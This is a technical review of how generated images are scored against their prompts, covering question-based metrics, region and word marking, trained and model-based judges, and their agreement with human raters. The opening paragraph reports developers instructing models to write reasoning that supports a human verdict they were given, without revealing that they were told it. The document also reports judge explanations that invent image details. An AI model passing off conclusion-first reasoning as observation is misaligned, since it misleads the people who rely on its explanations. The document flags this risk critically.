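A written reason can also mislead. *REVEALER* (2025) describes an evaluator that gives each element of the prompt its own boxes, reasoning and verdict. To correct reasoning that reaches the wrong verdict, its developers give a model the human verdict and tell it to write reasoning that supports that verdict, without mentioning that it was told the answer. Guo and colleagues likewise had Gemini write reasoning from the raters' marks and scores, and trained ImageDoctor on the result. Such reasoning can sound like an observation even when the model started from the conclusion, so a rater should check it against the image.

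### Matching questions to parts of the image

It is also possible to get locations from questions, without collecting any marks. Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-FineEval*, divide the image as well as the prompt:

1. GPT-4 writes questions about single things, questions about relations between things, and general questions about the whole prompt.
2. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. The method also merges every pair of boxes into a larger one that could show a relation.
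3. A VQA model answers each question about a single thing for every object box, and each question about a relation for every merged box. The question's score is the highest probability of "yes" that any box gets.
4. The general questions go to the whole image and make up half of the final score. Questions about things and questions about relations make up a quarter each.

The boxes help keep one object's properties separate from another's. If the picture has a blue bicycle and a red ball, a VQA model that processes the whole image may confuse the two colours. When each object is in its own box, the model can check the bicycle's colour without processing the ball.

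Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on images from six models, using human ratings from a benchmark called T2I-CompBench. These are average Spearman correlations:

| Kind of prompt | TIFA | Decompositional-Alignment-Score | T2I-FineEval | T2I-CompBench's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
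| Spatial relations | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Other relations | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Complex prompts | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The fairest comparison is with the Decompositional-Alignment-Score, which used the same VQA model on the whole image. Dividing the image helped with colour, shape and spatial relations but made no difference for the other three. For spatial relations, the benchmark's own measure, which uses an object detector instead of a VQA model, was still better.

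These correlations are with ratings of the whole image. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test whether the best box for a question is the right one, and for a missing object it can't be. Suppose the detector finds only the two dogs, and the VQA model gives these probabilities of "yes":

| Question | Left dog's box | Right dog's box | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a brown dog? | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
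| Is there a red bicycle? | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The bicycle correctly gets a low score, but its highest-scoring box is the one around the right-hand dog. The method can show where the image satisfies part of the prompt, because a high score identifies a box that fits, but a low score only means that no box fits.

### A list of objects next to the image

*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) gives raters separate ways to report missing objects and flawed areas. It covers image editing as well as generation, with 14 image models and about 20,000 human annotations. Before a rater sees an image, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the objects the image should contain, and another program divides the image into numbered segments. The rater gives four scores, ticks any listed object that is missing, wrong or distorted, and selects any segment with a visible flaw. A rater who gives less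 than full marks must select a problem or describe one in writing.

Raters can tick "bicycle" on the list to report that it is missing, so they don't have to choose a place for it in the image. Like a set of generated questions, the list may be incomplete. Raters can type in an unlisted item or draw their own box, but that takes more effort than ticking a listed one. A list of objects also has no obvious entry for spatial relations such as "beside".

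The image models scored worst on screenshots and information graphics, averaging about 0.55 out of 1, compared with about 0.78 for artworks and photorealistic images. Some typical errors in graphics are as hard to locate in the image as a missing object. For example, if the percentages in a pie chart don't add up to 100, each slice may still look fine on its own.

Gemini's scores for prompt relevance had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the average of two raters' scores, slightly above the 0.67 for a third rater. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that such models can rank images about as well as people but do not explain specific errors well. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the model gave only scores in their comparison, while the raters also marked objects and segments.

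### A question, a word or a region

The table shows each kind of feedback a rater would get on six pictures for the prompt "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle". The questions are DSG's, and the words and regions follow RichHF-18K's instructions except in the last row.

| Fault | Failed question | Marked word | Marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | Is there a bicycle? (and the two that depend on it) | bicycle | None |
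| Blue bicycle | Is the bicycle red? | red | The bicycle |
| One dog is black | Are the dogs brown? | brown | The black dog |
| Three dogs | Are there two dogs? | two | None |
| Bicycle far behind the dogs | Are the dogs beside the bicycle? | beside | None |
| An added cat | None | None | The cat |

A region is most useful when the faulty thing is visible and there are others like it. Only the region shows which dog is the black one. A region can also show something the prompt never mentioned. The instructions for SDG-30K count extra objects as mismatches, so an annotator would box the cat, even though no word in the prompt and no question refers to it. But a region marked without a reason can be unclear. A mark on the bicycle could mean that its colour is wrong, its wheels are bent, or it is in the wrong place.

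Marking a word in the prompt works well for the missing bicycle, and it doesn't depend on a language model to write good questions. A mark can also be more precise than a question when a prompt mentions two similar things. If the prompt describes a sleeping dog and a barking dog, a mark on the second "dog" can only refer to the barking one. However, a mark on "bicycle" doesn't show whether the image model simply left the bicycle out or drew a scooter instead.

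The number of marked words also depends on the raters' instructions. For the missing bicycle, RichHF-18K's raters would mark one of the seven words. Raters who judge each word separately, as in Gecko's word-level ratings, might mark four. The count is therefore a poor score unless all raters follow the same rule.

A failed question is the most explicit of the three, because the rater can read in it what the image should have shown. It is also easy to check, at least for a simple fact. But the rater still has to search the image, which takes longer when the scene is crowded.

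The three work best together, with a region marking the black dog and a word or question identifying the missing bicycle. A blank heatmap is the riskiest to rely on alone, because a perfect image and an image with no bicycle can both produce one.

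## How closely do the scores agree with human raters?

A failed question helps a rater only if the answer behind it is right, while a developer comparing image models can tolerate many wrong answers. Researchers therefore measure agreement with people at four levels:

- **One question:** whether the VQA model gives the same answer as a person. The measure is the share of matching answers.
- **One image:** whether images with higher scores also have higher human ratings. The measure is a correlation over images from many prompts.
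- **Two images from one prompt:** whether the image that people prefer has the higher score. The measure is the share of pairs on which the score and the people agree.
- **Image models:** whether the average scores put the models in the same order as people do.

### Wrong answers, right ranking

Cho and colleagues collected three human answers to each of DSG's questions about images that three image models generated from the DSG-1k prompts. PaLI's answers matched people's answers on 73.8% of the questions, mPLUG's on 72.1% and InstructBLIP's on 70.4%.

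The table compares the average scores from PaLI's answers with those from people's answers. (The Imagen and Muse models were variants of the published ones.)

| Image model | Score from PaLI's answers | Score from people's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 21.4 |
| Muse | 83.4 | 63.1 | 20.3 |
| Imagen | 83.9 | 66.2 | 17.7 |

PaLI scored all three models far too high but still put them in the right order. On average, PaLI's answers gave credit for about 83% of the questions, while people's answers gave credit for about 63%. PaLI and people disagreed on 26% of the questions. If all these figures cover the same questions, PaLI wrongly gave credit on about 23% and wrongly withheld it on only about 3%. The order was still right because PaLI was too generous to all three models by similar amounts.

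The same figures imply that a program that answered "yes" to every question would have matched people on about 63% of them, which makes the 73.8% less impressive. Krippendorff's alpha between PaLI and people, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.34.

PaLI's higher scores also made the models look more alike. Imagen beat Stable Diffusion by 7.1 points in the human ratings but by only 3.4 points in PaLI's. A developer who relied on PaLI would pick the right model but underestimate how much better it was. Ranking three models is also a weak test, because a random order has a one in six chance of being right.

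Random errors matter much less for ranking models than for judging a single image, because they average out over many images. If model A's image always shows 10 percentage points more of the prompt than model B's, and each image's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 25 points, A's image scores higher on a single prompt only about 61% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the error in the average difference falls to about one point, so A almost always has the higher average score.

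Averaging does not help if the errors favour one model's images. On DSG-1k's 100 prompts that defy common sense, people gave Imagen the highest score (79.6) and Stable Diffusion the lowest (69.6). PaLI gave Imagen the lowest score (82.8), below Stable Diffusion (84.4) and Muse (84.9). Cho and colleagues count this among the sets on which PaLI's scores closely tracked people's. That is fair for the general level of the scores but not for the order of the models.

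### One image or two

Wiles and colleagues compared scores with several forms of human rating on the same images. TIFA, DSG and Gecko all used PaLM-2 to write the questions and PaLI to answer them, so the differences between them come from the methods. The table also includes CLIP and the related PyramidCLIP, which both compare the whole image with the whole prompt. The word-level and Likert columns show Spearman correlations, and the last column shows how often each score matched people's side-by-side choices.

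| Prompts | Method | Word-level | Likert | Side-by-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko(R) | CLIP | 0.14 | 0.16 | 54.4% |
| Gecko(R) | PyramidCLIP | 0.26 | 0.27 | 64.3% |
| Gecko(R) | TIFA | 0.26 | 0.34 | 41.7% |
| Gecko(R) | DSG | 0.35 | 0.47 | 49.6% |
| Gecko(R) | Gecko | 0.41 | 0.55 | 62.1% |
| Gecko(S) | CLIP | 0.25 | 0.18 | 67.2% |
| Gecko(S) | PyramidCLIP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 70.7% |
| Gecko(S) | TIFA | 0.39 | 0.32 | 53.2% |
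| Gecko(S) | DSG | 0.45 | 0.45 | 58.1% |
| Gecko(S) | Gecko | 0.47 | 0.52 | 74.6% |

Gecko led everywhere except on Gecko(R)'s pairs, where PyramidCLIP was slightly ahead. But its apparent lead over DSG depended on the form of rating. On Gecko(S), it led DSG by only 0.02 with word-level ratings and 0.07 with Likert ratings, but by 16.5 percentage points on pairs.

PyramidCLIP was much weaker than DSG on single images but much better on pairs. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one prompt asks for pixel art and another for a photograph, and each has two images:

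| Image | Human rating | Whole-image similarity | Question-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel art, first image | 5 | 0.31 | 5/6 |
| Pixel art, second image | 4 | 0.29 | 5/6 |
| Photograph, first image | 2 | 0.36 | 2/6 |
| Photograph, second image | 1 | 0.34 | 2/6 |

The similarity score is higher for the better image in both pairs. Over all four images, however, its Spearman correlation with the ratings is −0.6, because it gives photographs higher values than pixel art whether or not they match their prompts. The question-based score has a correlation of 0.89, but it gives both images in each pair the same value.

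Both effects probably contributed to the real results. Comparing two images from one prompt removes any shift in scale between prompts, which helps PyramidCLIP. It also exposes DSG's frequent ties.

Metrics that give the whole image a single score don't always do well on side-by-side comparisons, though. VNLI, a model that Yarom and colleagues trained to judge whether a text matches an image, had a Likert correlation of 0.49 on Gecko(R), higher than DSG's, but matched only 54.4% of the raters' side-by-side choices. One possible reason is that VNLI can process only the first 82 tokens (words or parts of words) of a prompt, and some of Gecko(R)'s prompts are much longer.

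Human ratings of single images don't perfectly predict side-by-side choices either. Wiles and colleagues tested this on the prompts where raters agreed best, and all three forms of single-image rating predicted the preferred image about 70% of the time. Gecko's 62% and 75% are not far from that, although they come from the full sets of prompts.

The order of the methods changes again when they are used to rank whole image models. Wiles and colleagues compared the four image models two at a time, on the prompts where raters agreed most, and counted only statistically significant differences. CLIP sometimes ranked the worse model higher. The other scores never did, though some missed a real difference or found one where people saw none. Gecko got every comparison right. DSG was worse than CLIP at choosing between two images but better at choosing between two models. This is probably because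 DSG's many ties stop it from choosing between images but don't favour either model, while CLIP's errors favour some models' images.

People rank models differently depending on how researchers ask them to judge the images, so an automatic score can't agree with all of their rankings. On Gecko(R), Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the second-highest average Likert rating of the four models and Imagen the lowest. When raters instead answered questions about the same models' images, the two swapped places.

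### How rater disagreement limits a correlation

Suppose that each human rating is the image's true value plus random noise. Even a perfect score, which always gives the true value, can't predict the noise. Its correlation with the ratings is then:

highest possible correlation = √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between images. It equals the correlation between the ratings of two equally good raters who work independently. If that correlation is 0.5, even a score that captured the real differences perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one rater's ratings.

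Averaging several raters raises this limit because some of the noise cancels. With k raters and a correlation of r between any two of them, the reliability of their average is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three raters and r = 0.5, this gives 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the limit rises to 0.87. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a better result against one rater than against the average of three.

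This limit covers only random disagreement. Raters can agree closely with each other while using a different standard from the one the score measures, and then adding raters doesn't improve the score's agreement with them.

### People's own answers as a score

*EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to test how much is lost by averaging answers about parts of a prompt. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from real users and had GPT-4 help create another 2,000 that test particular skills, such as counting. Twenty image models generated about 40,000 images from these prompts. GPT-4 also split each prompt into elements, such as an object or a colour, and wrote a yes/no question about each element.

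Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 and marked whether each element was present. They could also report that GPT-4 had split the prompt badly. If their overall ratings differed by two points or more, Han and colleagues collected more ratings, up to six per image. The dataset has about a million human annotations.

A quarter of the data served as a test set. The table shows how often each method agreed with people about individual elements, and how closely the average score across a prompt's elements tracked the overall human rating.

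| Source of the element scores | Elements judged correctly | Spearman correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA with Qwen2-VL | 64.5% | 0.41 |
| VQ2 with LLaVA-1.6 | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| VQ2 with mPLUG-Owl3 | 66.4% | 0.50 |
| VQ2 with Qwen2-VL | 67.9% | 0.54 |
| PN-VQA with Qwen2-VL | 68.2% | 0.57 |
| FGA-BLIP2 (trained on EvalMuse-40K) | 76.8% | 0.68 |
| People's own element labels | – | 0.73 |

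More accurate answers didn't always bring a score closer to human ratings. VQ2 judged more elements correctly with LLaVA-1.6 than with mPLUG-Owl3, but its correlation with human ratings was lower. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each answer falls, while the average also reflects the model's confidence. For VQ2 and PN-VQA, Han and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, so those percentages are slightly inflated.

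Han and colleagues introduced PN-VQA to deal with VQA models' tendency to say "yes" too often. It asks the model whether the answer to a question is "yes", then separately whether it is "no". Suppose the model agrees with a probability of 0.8 the first time and 0.7 the second. The score is (0.8 + 1 − 0.7)/2, or 0.55, so the model is nearly undecided. With Qwen2-VL, asking both ways gave a correlation with human ratings of 0.575, compared with 0.541 for the positive question alone and 0.556 for the negative one.

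The most important row of the table is the last, where people judged every element themselves. The average of their labels had a correlation of only 0.73 with the overall ratings, so a VQA model that copied those labels perfectly would do no better. The correlation for the human labels was 0.78 on the prompts written to test skills and 0.69 on those from real users.

The main reason is probably that people don't give every element equal weight. If a prompt asks for "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle, highly detailed", a picture without dogs is much worse than one without fine detail, but a plain average treats the two faults alike. Noise in the element labels may also contribute. Noise in the overall ratings can't be the main reason, because other methods agreed more closely with the same ratings. FGA-BLIP2 also gives a direct score for the whole image, which had a correlation of 0.77.

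### Evaluators trained on human ratings

FGA-BLIP2 is a vision-language model that Han and colleagues trained on the rest of EvalMuse-40K to predict both the overall rating and the element labels. The comparison with VQAScore, which had no such training, shows how well its advantage carries over to other datasets. These are Spearman correlations with overall ratings:

| Dataset | VQAScore | FGA-BLIP2, whole image | Difference |
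|---|---|---|---|
| EvalMuse-40K | 0.488 | 0.774 | 0.286 |
| TIFA's images | 0.695 | 0.760 | 0.065 |
| RichHF-18K | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.030 |
| GenAI-Bench | 0.553 | 0.564 | 0.010 |

FGA-BLIP2 had a large lead only on EvalMuse-40K, the dataset that supplied its training examples. Much of what it learned was probably specific to that dataset's prompts, image models and raters, so a developer whose prompts or images differ should not expect a correlation near 0.77.

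A later method raised the result on EvalMuse-40K further. *Instruction-augmented Multimodal Alignment for Image-Text and Element Matching* (Yue, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained general multimodal models to choose one of 15 rating levels. The method multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results. If the model gives level 10 a probability of 0.6 and level 12 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 10.8. This distinguishes images that would get the same rating if the method took only the most likely level. Another trained model first judges the elements, and its judgements are included in the input for the overall rating.

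The method won the image-text alignment track of a 2025 competition on judging generated images, and its correlation on EvalMuse-40K was 0.830. But InternVL2.5, one of the models Yue and colleagues started from, reached 0.726 without training on the dataset. VQAScore reached 0.488 and FGA-BLIP2 reached 0.774, so by early 2025 general models had made up most of the difference between those two.

Developers already use trained evaluators to compare their products. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a technical report on an image model, uses both FGA-BLIP2 and VQAScore and reports that the results "closely mirror manual appraisals". This is agreement on the ranking of models, the easiest of the four levels to achieve, and the model's developers, who made the judgement, have an interest in the result.

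### Training on decomposed judgements

A trained evaluator can also learn from another model's judgements. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation for Text-to-image Generation*, had GPT-4o judge 14,000 images in small steps and then trained a much smaller open model, MiniCPM-V-2.6, to do the same:

1. GPT-4o lists the things in the prompt, their properties and the relations between them. It turns these into questions and adds others about how realistic and attractive each thing looks.
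2. It describes the image and answers the questions from it.
3. It compares each answer with the prompt, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 0 to 10.
4. It combines the results into an overall explanation and score.

GPT-4o answers the questions before it does the comparison so that the prompt is less likely to influence its answers. In a small test on 150 images, combining the two steps lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.505 to 0.404.

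Tu and colleagues tested the methods against the average of three raters' scores. In this table, "one overall judgement" means VIEScore, an earlier method in which a model rates the image directly.

| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| TIFA with mPLUG | 0.325 |
| DSG | 0.458 |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o, one overall judgement | 0.555 |
| GPT-4o, decomposed judgement | 0.557 |
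| MiniCPM-V-2.6, trained on overall judgements | 0.510 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, trained on decomposed judgements | 0.580 |

Decomposition made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but it made GPT-4o's judgements more useful for training the smaller model. The smaller model did slightly better than GPT-4o.

The comparison with TIFA, DSG and VQAScore is less fair, because the human scores also covered visual appearance, which those methods aren't designed to measure. When Tu and colleagues tested their trained model on the TIFA benchmark instead, its correlation was 0.606, compared with 0.592 for TIFA itself.

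Tu and colleagues give an upper bound of about 0.95, the correlation between each rater and the average of all three. But that average includes the rater's own scores, so even three raters who scored at random would each have a correlation of about 0.58 with it. A correlation of 0.95 with the average means that the correlation between two of these raters was probably about 0.85, and that a fourth rater's correlation with the average would have been about 0.90. That is still far above the score's 0.580, so disagreement among raters explains little of the remaining gap.

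### Recent models as judges

By late 2025, general models were much better at judging individual elements. The developers of *REVEALER* tested several methods on EvalMuse-40K's element labels:

| Method | Elements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 65.5% |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 76.8% |
| TIFA with Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.4% |
| TIFA with Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% |
| REVEALER's steps with Gemini 3 Pro, no training | 83.4% |
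| REVEALER's trained model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 85.3% |

In Han and colleagues' tests a year earlier, TIFA reached 64.5% with Qwen2-VL. The method's basic idea was the same, so most of the roughly 17-point improvement probably came from better models. FGA-BLIP2's accuracy is the same in both papers, which suggests that the percentages are comparable. The correlations are not comparable, since *REVEALER* reports only 0.62 for FGA-BLIP2, lower than both figures Han and colleagues report.

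REVEALER first trained its own eight-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples to teach it the format of its judgements, then on about 20,000 harder ones, with rewards for correct boxes and verdicts. The training raised the model's accuracy from 65.9% to 85.3%, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Unlike FGA-BLIP2, it kept a clear lead on data it had not trained on. On RichHF-18K, for example, it scored 86.1%, compared with 80.8% for TIFA with Gemini 3 Pro.

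At the image level, the best recent judges can track human ratings about as well as another person does, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in ImagenWorld. The most recent results on pairs are older and come from Gecko, which reported 72% and 79% with Gemini Flash.

Good average accuracy is not enough for someone who reads the individual answers. If a judge is right about 81.3% of elements and its errors are independent, it gets all eight elements of a prompt right only 19% of the time. At 85.3% accuracy, it does so 28% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult images, so the actual percentages should be higher, but many lists would still contain at least one wrong answer.

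A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. REVEALER checked the model's reasoning on images where people had drawn boxes around the relevant elements. When the model placed its box badly, 46.2% of its explanations contained invented details, compared with 8.4% when the box was accurate. But 76.3% of its verdicts were still right when the box was badly placed. A measure that only compares verdicts with a person's would count those cases as successes, even when the explanation describes something that isn't in the image.

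## Which mismatches do the questions and answers miss?

A question-based score can be wrong because of the questions, the answers or the averaging. Better VQA models give fewer wrong answers, but they can't fix a question about the wrong thing, or an average that gives a missing dog the same weight as a wrong shade of brown.

### Prompts that say "no"

For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", DSG's question was whether there were cars, and only "yes" earned credit, so faithful images lost marks. Making "no" the expected answer would fix this, but an image could then earn credit by leaving things out. Suppose the prompt describes two brown dogs beside a bicycle that isn't red, and the picture shows only the dogs. If a VQA model answers "no" to "Is the bicycle red?", the image gets credit for the colour of a bicycle it doesn't contain.

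The repair therefore needs a second rule, that the image must first contain the bicycle. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 4,800 prompts about colours, materials and relations. For the prompt "a non-wooden bench", an image without a bench fails.

They also tested how well VQA models check such prompts. Three people labelled each of 600 images by answering a question about every object and every statement in the prompt. The questions were always phrased positively ("is the bench wooden?"), and the correct answer could be "no". Eight VQA models then judged the same images in three ways: with one question about the whole prompt, with the raters' separate questions, and with those questions reworded to include the negation ("is the bench non-wooden?"). The table shows results for six of the models, measured by Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's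 alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| VQA model | Whole prompt | Separate questions | Separate questions, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.101 |
| VQAScore's model | 0.336 | 0.499 | 0.486 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.353 | 0.690 | 0.502 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.484 | 0.695 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.482 | 0.697 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.482 | 0.743 | 0.665 |

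Newer models do much better than mPLUG, which TIFA recommended in 2023. The best one agrees with the majority of all three raters more than one rater agrees with the other two (0.656), though this comparison favors the models because the majority is a less noisy reference. But all eight models did worse when the question contained the negation, so it is better to ask whether the bench is wooden and expect "no".

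These results seem to contradict *DEPICT*, in which a single question handled negation far better than a list did. But only "yes" answers earned credit on the lists that failed there. Elfatairy and colleagues' test also favours separate questions, because its human labels came from the same questions.

(Elfatairy and colleagues' own checker asks no questions at all. It uses an object detector and fixed rules, so wording can't affect it, and it reached 0.720. They set some of its thresholds on 140 of the 600 images, which may flatter it a little.)

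An automatic check can also get the overall failure rate about right while mislabeling most individual cases. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), people found the unwanted thing still visible in 87.3% of the images from negated prompts, and the automatic score gave 85.3%. But when both sorted 600 cases into five possible outcomes, they agreed on only 42%, with a kappa of 0.09, so the individual labels were little better than guesses. A developer could still use the overall rate.

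### Details that people can't settle

Prompts from real users often ask for qualities such as "highly detailed" or "elegant". A language model turns these into questions, such as whether a cyberpunk city is highly detailed. Cho and colleagues found that raters disagreed about the answers, both with each other and with the VQA model. On the 200 real-user prompts in DSG-1k, the VQA model PaLI gave the expected answer to about 90% of the questions, while people gave it to about 47%, and PaLI and people agreed on only 47.6%. They agreed on 87.9% of the questions for TIFA's 160 prompts, which are mostly more concrete.

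Prompts that require specialist knowledge cause similar trouble. Someone who has never seen the video game *Breath of the Wild* can't tell whether a picture is in its style. Wiles and colleagues mention a prompt for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which a rater elsewhere may not recognise. These questions have right answers, unlike the question of whether something is "elegant", and a model may well answer them more accurately than the rater does. Counting every disagreement with the rater as the model's mistake would then underrate the model.

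Leaving out hard-to-judge prompts makes the ratings more consistent but the test less realistic. Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts on which raters agreed reasonably well under every form of single-image rating, which left 725 of the 1,000 prompts in Gecko(S) and 531 of the 1,000 in Gecko(R). In side-by-side ratings, which they did not use to select prompts, average agreement rose modestly, from an alpha of 0.49 to 0.54 on Gecko(S) and from 0.45 to 0.47 on Gecko(R).

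A method could instead drop individual questions. Gecko's first step already rates how visible each word of the prompt is, so it could skip "elegant" and still ask about everything else. But an image would then lose no points for being ugly, even though the user asked for something elegant.

### Things the prompt never mentioned

If the picture shows two brown dogs, a red bicycle and a cat, no question covers the cat. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) treats such additions as a different kind of error from failing to follow the prompt. Its examples include oranges added to "a bowl of apples" and a rider added to "a horse". The additions can also be attributes or relations. The paper argues that image models add these because they have learned what usually goes together.

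The paper's formal definition counts any object that appears in the image but not in the prompt. This is too broad to serve as a score, because the dogs have to stand somewhere, and the definition treats the lawn under them as just as much of an error as the cat. Whether an added object does any harm depends on what the user wanted, which the prompt often doesn't specify.

Checking for one particular unwanted thing is easier. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) studies what it calls over-realization, in which an image model draws something just because the prompt mentions it. Claude Opus 5, a general model, labels the images for this fault, and its labels agree fairly well with people's (kappa 0.70).

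The paper also replaces the word for the thing with a blank in the prompt and counts how often the thing still appears. Suppose a prompt describes a horse whose rider has gone home, and 30% of the pictures show a rider. If 25% still show one when "rider" is replaced with a blank, most of the riders come from the model's tendency to add them, not from the word. This check requires knowing in advance what to look for.

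### Wrong answers to good questions

How often a VQA model answers correctly depends heavily on what the question is about. The table shows how often PaLI matched people on DSG-1k's questions, and how often each gave the expected answer. (The last two columns are averages over the three image models.)

| Subject of the question | PaLI matches people | Expected answer from PaLI | Expected answer from people |
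|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 83.6% | 84% | 75% |
| Whole objects | 82.6% | 84% | 71% |
| Spatial relations | 78.3% | 68% | 54% |
| Count | 67.4% | 77% | 48% |
| Material | 59.1% | 78% | 48% |
| Shape | 53.9% | 85% | 49% |
| Style | 21.1% | 80% | 16% |
| Written text | 13.7% | 71% | 3% |

PaLI overrated the images in every row, but the error was fairly small for colour and whole objects. Its answers about style and written text were misleading. According to Cho and colleagues, it nearly always answered "yes" to questions about text as long as the image contained some text. For example, it answered "yes" when asked whether a panda's slide said "Diffusion Models", while people answered "no".

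(The figures for written text don't quite fit together. If every answer were a plain "yes" or "no", rates of 71% and 3% would force PaLI and people to match on at least a quarter of the questions. A caption in the same paper puts the matches at about 30%. The 13.7% may count questions that raters marked as invalid as mismatches.)

Some mismatches are missed because the question is ambiguous, even when the model reads the image correctly. One prompt asked for a sign that says "no dogs", with a smiling dog. When asked whether the sign said "no dogs", people answered "no" and PaLI answered "yes". Cho and colleagues explain that people took the question to mean whether the sign said *only* "no dogs". PaLI's answer is right if the sign just has to include those words. People's reading is more useful for judging the image, since someone who orders a sign doesn't want extra words on it, but the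 wording of the question didn't rule them out. Asking "Does the sign say 'no dogs' and nothing else?" would have removed the ambiguity.

A specialised program can help with some of these questions. When Cho and colleagues added one that reads text in images, PaLI's match rate on the text prompts rose from 60.3% to 66.8%. (This is higher than the figure in the table because the prompts also include questions about objects and other things.) Adding an object detector for counting lowered the match rate slightly, from 66.1% to 64.9%.

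Scores still missed fine distinctions in 2025. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a red ring finger and a red thumb. People removed the images that didn't fit their prompts, and a score passed if it was higher for the matching image and prompt than for the mismatched ones. Every open-source score tested failed at least 24% of the cases about body parts, where guessing would fail about half. Many also failed on negation. VQAScore did best overall when it used GPT-4o, so a stronger model helped.

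### Errors planted on purpose

Most tests of model judges compare the judges' scores with human ratings, which can hide rare kinds of error. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) instead added errors to good images and checked whether four recent models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5) detected them.

They started with 750 prompts and an image for each. Gemini then wrote an instruction for one edit, such as changing "STOP" on a sign to "STO", and an image editor carried it out. People reviewed every result. This gave 1,844 images with a real error, of 21 kinds in four groups:

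- **Visual fidelity:** a dog in place of a cat, a blue ball that should be red, or a car where the prompt forbids cars.
- **Scene coherence:** a photorealistic person in a cartoon, or a modern watch in a historical scene.
- **Physical plausibility:** a shadow that points towards the light, or ice that should have melted.
- **Text rendering:** misspelt or missing words, or the wrong label on a diagram.

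Another 519 edits were harmless and should not have affected the judgement.

The models judged the images in three formats. In the first, they scored one image at a time, and any change in the score after the edit counted as noticing the error. In the second, they saw the original and the edited image together and had to prefer the original. In the third, they scored the edited image with the original as a reference, and anything below full marks counted. For the first two formats, Khan and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of criteria to judge separately, such as completeness and accuracy. The ranges cover the four models:

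| Format | Real errors noticed | Harmless edits that also changed the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 45–54% | 32–45% |
| One image, separate criteria | 54–67% | 40–57% |
| Two images | 64–69% | 65–80% |
| Two images, separate criteria | 74–82% | 81–89% |
| One image with a reference | 70–78% | 64–70% |

Khan and colleagues recommend showing two images and using separate criteria, which caught the most errors. The right-hand column makes that advice less convincing. When the edit was harmless, the models should have rated the two images equally good, but they usually picked one. The paper's definition of the measure implies that they usually picked the original. If so, something other than the planted error, perhaps slight traces of the editing, may have decided many of the comparisons. In that case, a preference between two images is weak evidence that either has a fault.

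When images are scored one at a time, harmless edits change the score less often, but about half of the real errors are missed. Gemini's score changed for 54% of the errors and 45% of the harmless edits, so a changed score is only weak evidence of an error.

The models' explanations sometimes mentioned an error that their scores didn't reflect, especially when the models were given only one image. A person who reads the explanation would catch a few more errors than one who sees only the score. More computation before answering didn't reliably help.

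Errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to notice, and errors of scene coherence were the easiest. Text errors were particularly hard to notice in the format with a reference image. This suggests that written text, the category where PaLI did worst in 2023, is still difficult for models, though this test is harder than asking what a sign says. The good result for scene coherence doesn't mean that models can now judge style, because a mixed-up "cartoon" is much easier to spot than a poor imitation of Studio Ghibli.

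None of the judges in this study answered questions generated from the prompt. The gain from separate criteria suggests that a question such as "Does the sign say 'STOP'?" might catch a missing letter that an overall score misses. But such questions would rarely catch the backwards shadow, because few prompts specify where a shadow should fall.

### When the average hides the fault

Even when every question is good, averaging the answers can make a serious fault look like a small one. For the prompt "two brown dogs beside a red bicycle", one picture might have no bicycle and another a blue one. For the first, the VQA model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether there is a bicycle, but still answer "yes" when asked whether the bicycle is red and whether the dogs are beside it. If it answers every question about the second correctly, each picture gets one "no", and their average scores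 are the same.

| Picture | Questions answered "no" | Plain average | Average with DSG's dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | Is there a bicycle? | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| Blue bicycle | Is the bicycle red? | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The plain average gives the two pictures the same score, although most people would say the first is much worse. DSG's dependencies correct this by counting as failed the two questions that make no sense without a bicycle.

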